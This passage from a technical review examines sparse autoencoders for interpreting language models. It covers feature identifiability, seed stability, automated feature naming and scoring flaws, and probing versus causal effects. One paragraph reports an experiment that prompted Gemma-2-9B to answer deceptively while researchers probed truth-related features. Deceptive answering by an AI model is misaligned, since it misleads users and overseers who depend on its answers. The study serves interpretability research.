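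Locatello and colleagues used deep nonlinear decoders in their experiments, although on images and with dense codes of ten numbers. Across more than 12,000 trained models, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

Sparse codes violate several assumptions of these theorems:

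- A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs has no density.
- Features are often dependent. Every poodle is a dog, for example, and a top-k step makes features compete for k places.
- SAEs usually have more features than the activation has dimensions.

The theorems therefore do not apply as stated, but the features of a deep decoder may still be unidentifiable. Suppose that a "star" and a "coffee" feature are equally common, and that their values when active have the same distribution, either weak (between 1 and 2) or strong (between 3 and 4). Suppose we then move a feature's value to the other feature whenever it is strong and the other is inactive, and leave all other codes unchanged. The code (3.5, 0) becomes (0, 3.5) and vice versa.

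The new code has the same distribution and sparsity as the original. A ReLU decoder can reconstruct the data identically by undoing the exchange before computing the usual sum, because it can switch in the gaps between weak and strong values. But when only one of the two features is active, the new "star" feature responds to weak stars and strong coffee. A linear decoder cannot use this code, since the feature would need one direction at 1.5 and another at 3.5. A one-layer ReLU encoder cannot produce it either, so keeping the encoder simple rules out some of the alternative codes that a deep decoder allows.

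### Restrictions that make nonlinear features identifiable

Some remedies use more information from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear components become identifiable if they have enough structure over time, or if their distributions change with something observable, such as the subject in a medical study. Any alternative solution must then satisfy many more independence conditions. Language models' data also contain this kind of information, since text has an order and documents have sources, but SAE training can discard it. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained the SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* on token positions drawn at random from a store of activations.

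Other remedies restrict the decoder. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles. The local effects of all features would then have to be perpendicular and equally long, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions.

An additive decoder is a less severe restriction. It gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up:

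x̂ = b + g₁(z₁) + … + gₙ(zₙ)

In an additive decoder, each g can be a deep network, but features cannot interact. A small example shows how additivity can determine the features. Suppose the decoder (z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂²) remains additive after a smooth, invertible change from z₁ and z₂ to new features u₁ and u₂. The first output, z₁, must then be a sum a(u₁) + c(u₂). The second output is z₁² = a² + 2ac + c², and 2ac is an interaction unless a or c is constant. So z₁ depends on only one of the new features, and the same argument applies to z₂. Curvature helps here, because the linear decoder (z₁, z₂) has no squared outputs to rule out mixtures.

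Features can also be identifiable when the decoder allows limited interactions, if each feature's own curve is more complicated than the interactions. For example, if a decoder may contain products such as z₁z₂ but no interactions of degree three, an output z₁³ rules out linear mixtures of the features, because substituting z₁ = αu₁ + βu₂ produces the forbidden term 3α²βu₁²u₂. This argument does not apply to PolySAE, which allows cubic interactions as well as cubic curves. Rotating its code gives another decoder of the same form, so only the encoder and the sparsity of the code can rule out the rotation.

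An additive decoder cannot represent interactions between features, which are the usual reason for choosing a nonlinear decoder. Requiring additivity also does not exclude the one-feature path, which is additive because it has no second feature to interact with. The argument above compares only codes with the same number of features.

### Uniqueness of sparse linear dictionaries

For linear decoders, sparsity can be enough for the data to determine the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M. It also assumes that different codes with at most K active features give clearly different activations, and that every combination of K features occurs in sufficiently varied proportions.

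Under these conditions, they prove that another linear dictionary that meets the first condition and reproduces every activation exactly is the same dictionary in a different order, if any one of the following is true:

- It has M features and uses at most K at a time.
- It uses fewer than K at a time.
- It has fewer than M features and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

A smaller dictionary must therefore use at least 2K features on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that merges "sidewalk" and "tree" into "sidewalktree". This saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree on its own takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The theorem does not cover dictionaries that are too wide and use K or more features at a time.

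No theorem can guarantee that the data determine the features when the deep decoder is unrestricted. Swapping the strong activations for stars and coffee between two features gives different features but leaves the dictionary size, sparsity and reconstructions unchanged.

Even linear directions are not unique when features are nested. If "poodle" is active only when "dog" is, then for any λ ≥ 0

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − λd₁)

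where feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "poodle". Both versions are active on the same inputs, but the poodle direction differs. An analyst can then be sure of when a feature is active without being sure of its direction.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary with too few features still recovers the most common ones if its sparsity is right. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. None of these tests used activations from inside a language model.

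### Linear SAEs trained with different seeds

The theorem applies to exact dictionaries, but training only approximates one and can stop at many different solutions. The standard way to measure how much these solutions differ is to train several SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights and match their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They count a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues use the same threshold but compare only decoder directions, as do Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. All the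 SAEs in the table have linear decoders.

| Source | Model and SAE | A feature counts if it has a match in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | one other SAE | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | one other SAE | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, top-k, 64 active | at least 95% of the other SAEs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, L1 penalty, about 62 active | at least 95% of the other SAEs | 81% |
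| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, top-k, 64 active | both other SAEs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, top-k, 256 active | both other SAEs | 3% |

A linear decoder does not ensure that runs agree in practice. The percentages are not comparable across studies, because the models, dictionary sizes and criteria differ, but the comparisons within each study are informative. On GPT-2, the L1 penalty gave much more stable features than top-k but a worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The 3% for Pythia-70M partly reflects inactive features, but only about 16% of the active ones were stable. More training helps up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of features that reappeared in almost no other run levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

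The unstable features seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the code, reconstruction and next-word prediction worsened more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also lie in subspaces that reappear from seed to seed, even though their individual directions do not. To show how this can happen, the researchers built artificial data from 80 features with generic directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time. Each run recovered the plane but split it into different directions. For such features, as for those of bilinear autoencoders, it makes sense to compare subspaces as well as single features.

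A feature with a plausible description may not be stable. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature is active. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stability collapsed, but the features' descriptions could still score highly.

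Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' case for scaling SAEs up, though the two seem to conflict. As a dictionary grows, it can gain stable, common features while rare, unstable ones make up an increasing share of it. Peng and colleagues' proof guarantees recovery only for the common features.

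### Checks for a deep decoder

None of these seed studies used a deep decoder, and their main method depends on decoder directions, which a deep decoder does not have. Features can be matched by their activations instead. Researchers run both autoencoders on the same held-out tokens, correlate every feature of one with every feature of the other, and pair those with high correlations. Peng and colleagues matched features both ways and found somewhat lower agreement with activations, 60% and 66% for the two embedding models. Lim and colleagues used correlations to verify matches between directions. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the runner-up.

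Matching activations tests only the encoders. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds could have star features that activate on the same inputs but are decoded differently. For each matched pair, an analyst should also remove the feature from the same inputs in both autoencoders and compare how the reconstructions change. This is equivalent to comparing directions if the decoder is linear, but in a deep decoder the effect of removing a feature can depend on the input, so the comparison has to cover many inputs. Removing matched features two at a time also shows whether their interactions agree. Repeating the procedure on a randomly initialised model gives a baseline.

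Comparing decoders of different depths shows how much of the result comes from flexibility, but only if the decoders have about the same number of parameters. Abraham's decoder has about 38.9 million weights (24,576 × 1,536 + 1,536 × 768), while a linear decoder with the same number of features has 18.9 million. Giving the linear decoder about 50,700 features would match the sizes, as would shrinking the deep decoder's hidden layer from 1,536 units to about 745. If the deep decoder then has a lower error but its features are less consistent across seeds, the improvement may come from the decoder rather than from better features.

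Decoders with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. The function 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 hidden units and gives 1,024 straight segments, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 units gives at most 21. The deeper network's segments cannot be adjusted independently, so it cannot pass through 1,024 arbitrary points, but it can bend far more sharply. Several depths are therefore worth testing.

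Description length measures the cost of this flexibility directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of parts in an explanation, such as active features, from the number of bits needed to write it down. They credit an SAE variant that minimises bits instead of active features with avoiding unwanted feature splitting and giving a principled choice of dictionary size. For a deep decoder, the count has to include the decoder itself:

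total bits = bits for the decoder + bits for the codes + bits for the errors

The one-feature path has the sparsest possible code, but for activations of length 768 its decoder stores about 768 numbers per activation, as many as the activation itself, so it doesn't compress the data. A linear dictionary of 16,384 features stores 12.6 million numbers regardless of how many activations it encodes, which is about 0.01 per activation for a billion activations. With 64 active features, each code adds 64 positions and 64 values. The number of bits needed to store a trained decoder depends on how precise its weights need to be, which one can estimate by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the error rises.

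This count exposes memorisation well but is much less sensitive to subtler mixing. Undoing the exchange of strong stars and strong coffee takes only a few extra hidden units, which add almost nothing to the count when spread over a billion activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion that a good explanation is "hard to vary" counts against the exchange in principle. An explanation meets the criterion if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity, and removing the exchange from the encoder and decoder together would shorten both without reducing accuracy. However, ordinary training has no term that rewards shortening them.

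## Naming a feature from the inputs that activate it

Naming a feature requires only the encoder, so the procedure is the same for deep and linear decoders. Naming is also the practice that has been tested directly. Abraham scored the names of features from deep autoencoders on GPT-2 small and found them about as good as names from a standard SAE.

However, the test provides little information about the decoder. Shuffling a trained decoder's weights would make the reconstructions useless but leave every code, name and score unchanged. The decoder affects names only through training, which adjusts the encoder and decoder together.

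### From activating text to a score

An SAE can have millions of features, so language models do most of the naming. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the studied model and the encoder over a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
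2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 snippets of 32 tokens that activate the feature. Mark the active tokens, list their strengths and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, with new snippets, and check whether it can tell where the feature is active.

The third step has two common versions. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, half of the fuzzing items are activating snippets with correct marks, a quarter are activating snippets with wrong marks, and a quarter are inactive snippets with random marks. In simulation, an older method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every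 token, which costs at least five times as much.

Detection and fuzzing expose different mistakes. A description that lists the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

The choice of snippets also affects the description. Descriptions written from the strongest activations are concise but often fail on weaker ones, while descriptions written from the whole range can be too vague. The first problem is more serious for deep autoencoders. The feature in the earlier example activates weakly for stars and strongly for coffee, and a deep encoder and decoder can use it without losing accuracy. Its strongest snippets are all about coffee, so an explainer would call it "coffee", and a test on strong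 snippets would confirm the name. Paulo and colleagues take ten test snippets from each tenth of the activation range, and the name would fail on the star snippets in such a test.

### How poor descriptions score well

Random inactive snippets make an easy test because most text has nothing to do with any given feature. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only when the word refers to a river, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'bank'". With 50 activating snippets and 50 random ones, the scorer gets nearly everything right, because random snippets rarely contain the word. If the 50 inactive snippets instead use "bank" in the financial sense, its accuracy falls to 50%. A developer who commented on Abraham's post suspects that many such features get names that mention only the word because they are tested against random inactive snippets.

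A scorer can also do well on a balanced test when most of the snippets it would accept in ordinary text are false alarms. Paulo and colleagues say that less than 0.01% of text activates a typical feature, which is at most 100 snippets in a million. If there are 100, a scorer that recognises 95 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 97%. But it accepts about 10,000 inactive snippets, so fewer than 1% of the snippets it accepts activate the feature.

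The correct answers can even be predicted from the test items without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. In most activating snippets, the token with the strongest activation was in the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. The models evidently did not exploit the cue fully, but the items cannot show that a high score requires a good description.

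Descriptions can also fail on newly written text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9, even though text generated to match those descriptions never activated the features. In three cases the reason may be trivial, because the generated text began with the relevant words. The other five suggest that a description can fit the collected snippets and still be broader than the feature.

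Scores also vary with arbitrary choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the text source, the random draw of activating snippets, the explainer and the wording of descriptions for SAEs on two models. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most stable score, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change. Even for detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores changed much less, so averages over many features are more reliable than rankings of individual ones. But van der Ben and colleagues warn against attributing a difference between two SAE types to their design if it was measured with only one text source and one draw.

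### Abraham's deep autoencoders

In *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham trained three autoencoders on activations after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 7.5 billion tokens. Each had 24,576 features, of which a top-k step kept 128 active. The first was a standard SAE. The second had one dense layer (an ordinary ReLU layer with no sparsity step) on each side of the code, and the third had two. The third autoencoder's layer sizes were 768 → 1,536 → 3,072 → 24,576 → 3,072 → 1,536 → 768. The weight counts below are calculated from these sizes and exclude biases.

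| Dense layers on each side | Units in the dense layers | Weights | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.7 million | Baseline | Baseline |
| One | 1,536 | 77.9 million | Slightly higher | No lower |
| Two | 1,536 and 3,072 | 162.8 million | Slightly higher | No lower |

Abraham scored the features with Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. He also looked at snippets that activate four features from the one-layer version. He describes the features roughly as time; refusal, acceptance, requests and desire; physical sensation and adjectives; and the word "the". The features for time and "the" are about as clear as those from a standard SAE, while the one for refusal, acceptance, requests and desire is rather broad.

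In a separate experiment with 12,288 features, an autoencoder with one dense layer on each side reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of active features. Abraham expected this, because the deep version can represent everything the standard one can.

The scores support the conclusion that adding depth did not make the average scored feature harder to describe, at least on this layer of this model. The slightly higher detection scores are less informative because differences that small could come from which snippets were drawn. The deep versions also had two and four times as many weights as the standard SAE. To match its weight count while keeping the same dense layers, they would need about 11,520 and 4,224 features, respectively, instead of 24,576. Abraham suggests this kind of control but did not run it.

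The encoder was also deep, and scoring uses the encoder, so the experiment tests deep encoders at least as much as deep decoders. A cleaner test would pair a deep decoder with the standard one-layer encoder, as PolySAE does with its polynomial decoder. Abraham tried the reverse early on, a deep encoder with a linear decoder, but set it aside without scoring it thoroughly.

### Dead features

The deeper autoencoders had more dead features, which Abraham calls the biggest technical challenge of the project. Dead features also make the scores hard to compare across depths, because the pipeline leaves them out. Each average covers only the features still active after training, and these make up a different share of the total at each depth.

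Dead features could bias the average score up or down. If the features that die are the ones that would have been hardest to describe, the average rises even though no feature has improved. But an autoencoder with many dead features is effectively a smaller one, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller SAEs get lower scores. Abraham thinks the deep versions might be more interpretable than the standard one if both had equal numbers of dead features. Given this uncertainty, he makes no claim about which design is better.

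An average also doesn't show how many usable features a dictionary has. Suppose a standard SAE has 20,000 live features, 70% of them with good descriptions, and one with a deep decoder has 10,000, 80% of them well described. The deep one has the higher average but only 8,000 well-described features, compared with 14,000 in the standard one.

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text one checks, and which text. Abraham counts a feature as dead if it has been inactive for 1.5 million inputs. If its activations are independent, a feature that activates once in a million tokens has a 22% chance of being inactive for that long, but almost no chance of being inactive for the ten million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the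 features never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, as in training, 5% never activated, and with short passages from text closer to the training data, 1% never did.

Dead features may be avoidable in deep decoders. In the comments, Abraham reports that he has almost eliminated them with an extra penalty on the encoder's values before the top-k step. A developer recommends different optimisers, or starting training with more active features and gradually reducing the number. These reports are informal, and none repeats the interpretability comparison with few or no dead features.

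### Two readings of the result

Abraham offers two explanations for why deep autoencoders have interpretable features. The first is that superposition does not fully explain the success of SAEs. He argues that if a model stores features as directions and a single projection is enough to separate them, one would expect extra nonlinear layers to jumble them again. Perhaps people find sparse descriptions easier to understand, whatever the underlying geometry. The second explanation still relies on superposition, and proposes that the encoder's extra layers group linear features that often occur together and the decoder's extra layers separate them again.

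The first explanation assumes that extra layers would do damage, but they can also leave their input unchanged. Any number s equals ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), so two ReLU units can pass s through a layer. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, and Abraham's first dense layer has 1,536 units, twice as many, so his deep autoencoders can copy a standard SAE exactly. If training stays close to such a solution, superposition predicts interpretable features at every depth. The deep autoencoders' better reconstruction suggests that the extra layers do change their input, but it doesn't show how much the features depend on those changes.

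Abraham suggests comparing the encoder and decoder weights to look for the grouping and ungrouping described in the second explanation. He also leaves open whether ablating deep features would change GPT-2's behaviour predictably.

### Scores from randomly initialised models

Both explanations take for granted that a high score indicates a feature the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained standard top-k SAEs on each original model and on three versions with random weights:

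- All weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.
- The weights the model had before training began.

In a control experiment, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared.

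When 100 features from each SAE were scored by fuzzing, scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found that scores differed between the two. The random baseline sometimes matches the trained model, so one cannot assume that they will differ.

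A random model can do so well partly because its input is already structured. Each word has its own vector, and random layers can preserve much of the difference between words. A feature that responds to "the" is then easy to find and describe, even though the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 2 for one that responds equally to four. It rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores can fail to show the difference between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on random ones, not that the former learn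 nothing more.

Abraham's comparison has no such baseline, so it's unclear how much any of his three scores depends on what GPT-2 learned. It's also harder to assume that a deep autoencoder would give low entropy on a random model, because its encoder has hidden layers and could compute a complicated category from activations that merely preserve the input. Running the comparison on a random model would show whether that happens.

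### Single-feature probing with PolySAE

PolySAE allows a cleaner comparison than Abraham's study because its encoder is standard. Its decoder is nonlinear but shallow, so the results do not directly concern deep decoders. Koromilas and colleagues used six collections of labelled text, covering occupations, news topics, European languages, programming languages, product reviews and product categories. For each category, they selected the feature whose average activation differed most between texts inside and outside the category, and trained a classifier on that feature alone.

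They report the F1 score, which combines the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. PolySAE scored about 8 points higher on average. The table shows averages over the three sparsity steps. Its last column shows the gains Koromilas and colleagues report for classifiers with five features.

| Model | Standard SAE, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | PolySAE's lead, one feature | PolySAE's lead, five features |
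|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

On GPT-2, much of the lead disappears when the classifier can use five features, so the standard SAE has most of the same information but spreads it over more features. The lead with one feature is still useful for naming, since one feature is easier to describe than five. On Gemma, the largest and newest of the four models, the lead is small with one feature and almost vanishes with five. With the top-k step and five features, the standard SAE is 7 points ahead on Gemma.

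Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context and leave the individual features cleaner. This is plausible, but their tests do not isolate the effect of the product terms. Every version they compare on GPT-2 has a polynomial decoder, and part of the gain came from keeping the columns of U orthonormal. A comparison with a linear decoder that has the same orthonormal U would show how much of the improvement depends on the product terms.

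The reported Wasserstein distances are also roughly 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE. This distance is the average amount that the activations for one class would have to move to match the distribution of the other class. If a feature is always 0 outside a category and always 2 inside it, the distance is 2. Multiplying the feature by five raises the distance to 10 but doesn't help a classifier separate the classes. Differences in scale could therefore account for part of the increase. On Gemma's review-sentiment task with the top-k step, PolySAE's distance rose from 0.0044 to 0.0105 while its F1 score fell from 71.8 to 64.5.

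A feature can separate two classes of input perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose an activation has two entries that both equal 1 for French text and 0 for English, and the next layer depends only on the second. A feature that tracks the first entry identifies French perfectly, but removing its contribution to that entry does not change the model's output. Probing compares features with labels without running the rest of the model, so it cannot distinguish features the model uses from those it doesn't.

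A feature selected because it predicts a category may not represent that category. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the best single features for many classification tasks. One of them, selected for deciding whether a historical figure is male, responded to references to women. That feature is informative, but naming it after the task would get its meaning backwards. Others appeared unrelated to the meaning of their task.

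A feature's name can also fail to describe its effect when the decoder is linear. Paulo and colleagues scored how well a feature's description predicts the change in the model's output when they intervene on that feature. For SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, these scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

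### Names from decoder directions

Some methods skip the activating text and start from the decoder. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation and, at one layer, add the direction to its activations at a few chosen positions:

h′ = h + α n (d/‖d‖)

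Here h is the activation before the change, d is the decoder direction, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the change. The later layers then generate the description. Meng and colleagues train those layers on up to 48,000 pairs of features and existing descriptions, so that naming a new feature doesn't require searching through millions of tokens.

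The best version used Gemma 3 27B. Another language model judged that this version's descriptions agreed with the existing ones for 52% of test features, or 56% under stricter selection. Without training, the figure was below 2%. Agreement does not show that a description is correct, because the existing descriptions themselves come from activating text. Meng and colleagues also kept only features with clear, well-supported descriptions, so the figures do not apply to a whole dictionary. Where the two descriptions disagree, the new one sometimes looks better. For a feature that always peaks on the word "forever", the existing description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new one was "forever".

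With a deep decoder, a feature doesn't add a fixed d to the output. An analyst could decode the feature alone, as Evtimova and LeCun do for their displays, but that leaves out its interactions with other features. Removing the feature from the codes of real inputs and measuring how the output changes would include those interactions, but the changes may point in different directions on different inputs, and their average might not describe the change on any one input.

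The method could still be informative if the analyst runs it separately on several groups of inputs. Similar descriptions would suggest that the feature has one stable effect, and different ones would show that a single name is inadequate. This is speculative because Meng and colleagues tested only linear decoders. For PolySAE, the columns of C₁Uᵀ give one direction per feature, but a description based on them would ignore the interactions between features.

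### Checklist for scoring deep features

- **Hard negatives.** Include inactive snippets that resemble the activating ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses snippets that activate another feature with a similar decoder direction. For a deep decoder, choose the other feature by how strongly its activations correlate with those of the feature under test, or search for inactive snippets that contain the same words.
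- **Dead-feature counts.** For every depth, report how many features are alive on the same text and how many the pipeline scored. Give the number of features above a fixed score as well as the average.
- **A random-model baseline.** Train an autoencoder of each depth on a randomly initialised copy of the studied model and score it in the same way. Compare the gap between trained and random across depths, along with the entropy over tokens.
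- **Shuffled descriptions.** Score each feature with another feature's description. If the score barely drops, the test items are giving away the answers.
- **Repeated draws.** Use the same explainer, scorer and text for all depths, and repeat the test with new random snippets. A difference between depths means little if it is no larger than the difference between draws.

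## Predicting outputs from feature activations

An analyst can use feature codes to predict a label, the reconstruction or the model's output. This involves two different tasks. In the first, the analyst collects many codes, records something about each input, such as whether the model answered correctly, and fits a statistical readout that predicts it from the code. The readout doesn't use the decoder, so the procedure is the same for a linear decoder and a deep one. The second task is to calculate what each active feature contributes to the reconstruction. This requires the decoder, and if the decoder is nonlinear, several reasonable methods give different answers.

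### Readouts on codes and on reconstructions

An analyst can also fit a readout on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the code z. This makes little difference when both the readout and the decoder are linear, because a readout with weights w gives

w·x̂ = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₙ(w·dₙ)

which is also a linear readout of the code. With a deep decoder, the same readout is a nonlinear function of the code. The ReLU decoder in the Starbucks example computes a brand component from the star and coffee features, so a linear readout on its reconstructions can pick out the brand directly. A linear readout on its codes has only the two separate values to work with. If a readout does much better on reconstructions than on codes, the decoder is doing part of the work.

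Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can affect a readout differently. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25. If we refit a ridge readout, which is a linear readout with a penalty on large weights, for a label that applies only to the first token, only the first SAE changes its predictions.

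Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs to preserve readouts as well as activations. "Decoder" in the title means a refitted linear readout, and the SAEs themselves have ordinary linear decoders. For n activations stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the matrix

K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of n labels into the predictions of the best ridge readout, where λ sets the penalty. Deshpande computes this matrix for the activations and for their reconstructions, applies both to random labels, and adds the squared difference between the predictions to the training loss.

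On GPT-2 small, the new SAE distorted readouts 10.6–11.4% less than the standard SAE in three pairs of training runs, with about the same reconstruction error and sparsity. The new SAE was clearly better for 67–69% of random labels, and the standard one was clearly better for 9–10%.

Better readouts came with mixed effects on the model's behaviour. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, its predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with a standard SAE. But on sentences where the model has to choose the right one of two names, accuracy was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower. Readouts can improve without behaviour improving because the readouts are refitted and GPT-2's next layer is not. If every reconstruction were the true activation rotated in the same way, refitted readouts would make the same predictions as before, but the next layer would receive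 activations it cannot use. Concepts also did not become concentrated in fewer features. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, readouts limited to five features did slightly worse.

The extra loss depends only on activations and reconstructions, so one could train a deep decoder to minimize it. A good score would then be weak evidence about the features. For example, the one-feature path through the stored activations reconstructs them exactly, so it preserves every readout.

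### Features that predict errors without causing them

A feature can also predict the model's output without influencing it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using linear SAEs on two Gemma 3 models. They fitted readouts on feature activations to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. At the last token of the prompt, the readouts reached an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

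Such a readout might depend on the layout of the question instead of its content, so the researchers measured how strongly each feature's activation depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and text properties such as length and topic. They excluded features that scored above the 80th percentile on any of the four measures. They then selected features for predictive value and alignment with the answer letters, which left 55 for the main experiment.

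They then edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by up to four standard deviations. Edits on the question or option tokens corrected only 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. At the last token, where many of the best predictors came from, editing the selected features changed the model's preference between answers less than editing random ones did.

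Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations from SAE features. Its readouts reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for readouts on randomly chosen features. Of the 711 features its readouts used, 95.5% failed the layout test in every setting where HalluSAE had selected them. Some features will always fail because the test uses percentiles, but only 59% of all features would fail if the four measures were independent. Editing HalluSAE's features changed the model's preferences about eleven times as much as editing the study's own selected features, but did not correct detectably more answers. The typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of inputs and the typical feature selected by the study on about 0.1%, so the two sets are not closely matched.

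Single features may be too small a unit, since a model could spread a decision over many of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed features in groups. They started from a linear probe for the truth of factual statements and instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of a linear SAE by the inner product w·dᵢ between the probe's weights and each feature's decoder direction, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12.

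Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for estimated effect on the model's answer changed that answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. Some of this difference is expected, because only the first group was chosen for its estimated effect on the answer. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The removals did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

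The inner product w·dᵢ also does not depend on how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues selected another 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output on real inputs. Removing those changed 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 with the largest inner products changed 6.1%.

A readout that detects errors can still be valuable even if none of its features causes them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends comparing the readout with a supervised probe on the original activations, given the same information, to see whether the features add anything.

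Both teams also used decoder directions to select features. Tiwari and colleagues multiplied them by the probe's weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which multiplies zᵢdᵢ by the difference between the model's output vectors for the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer. Neither calculation can be applied directly to a deep decoder, because it has no such directions.

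### Dividing a reconstruction among its features

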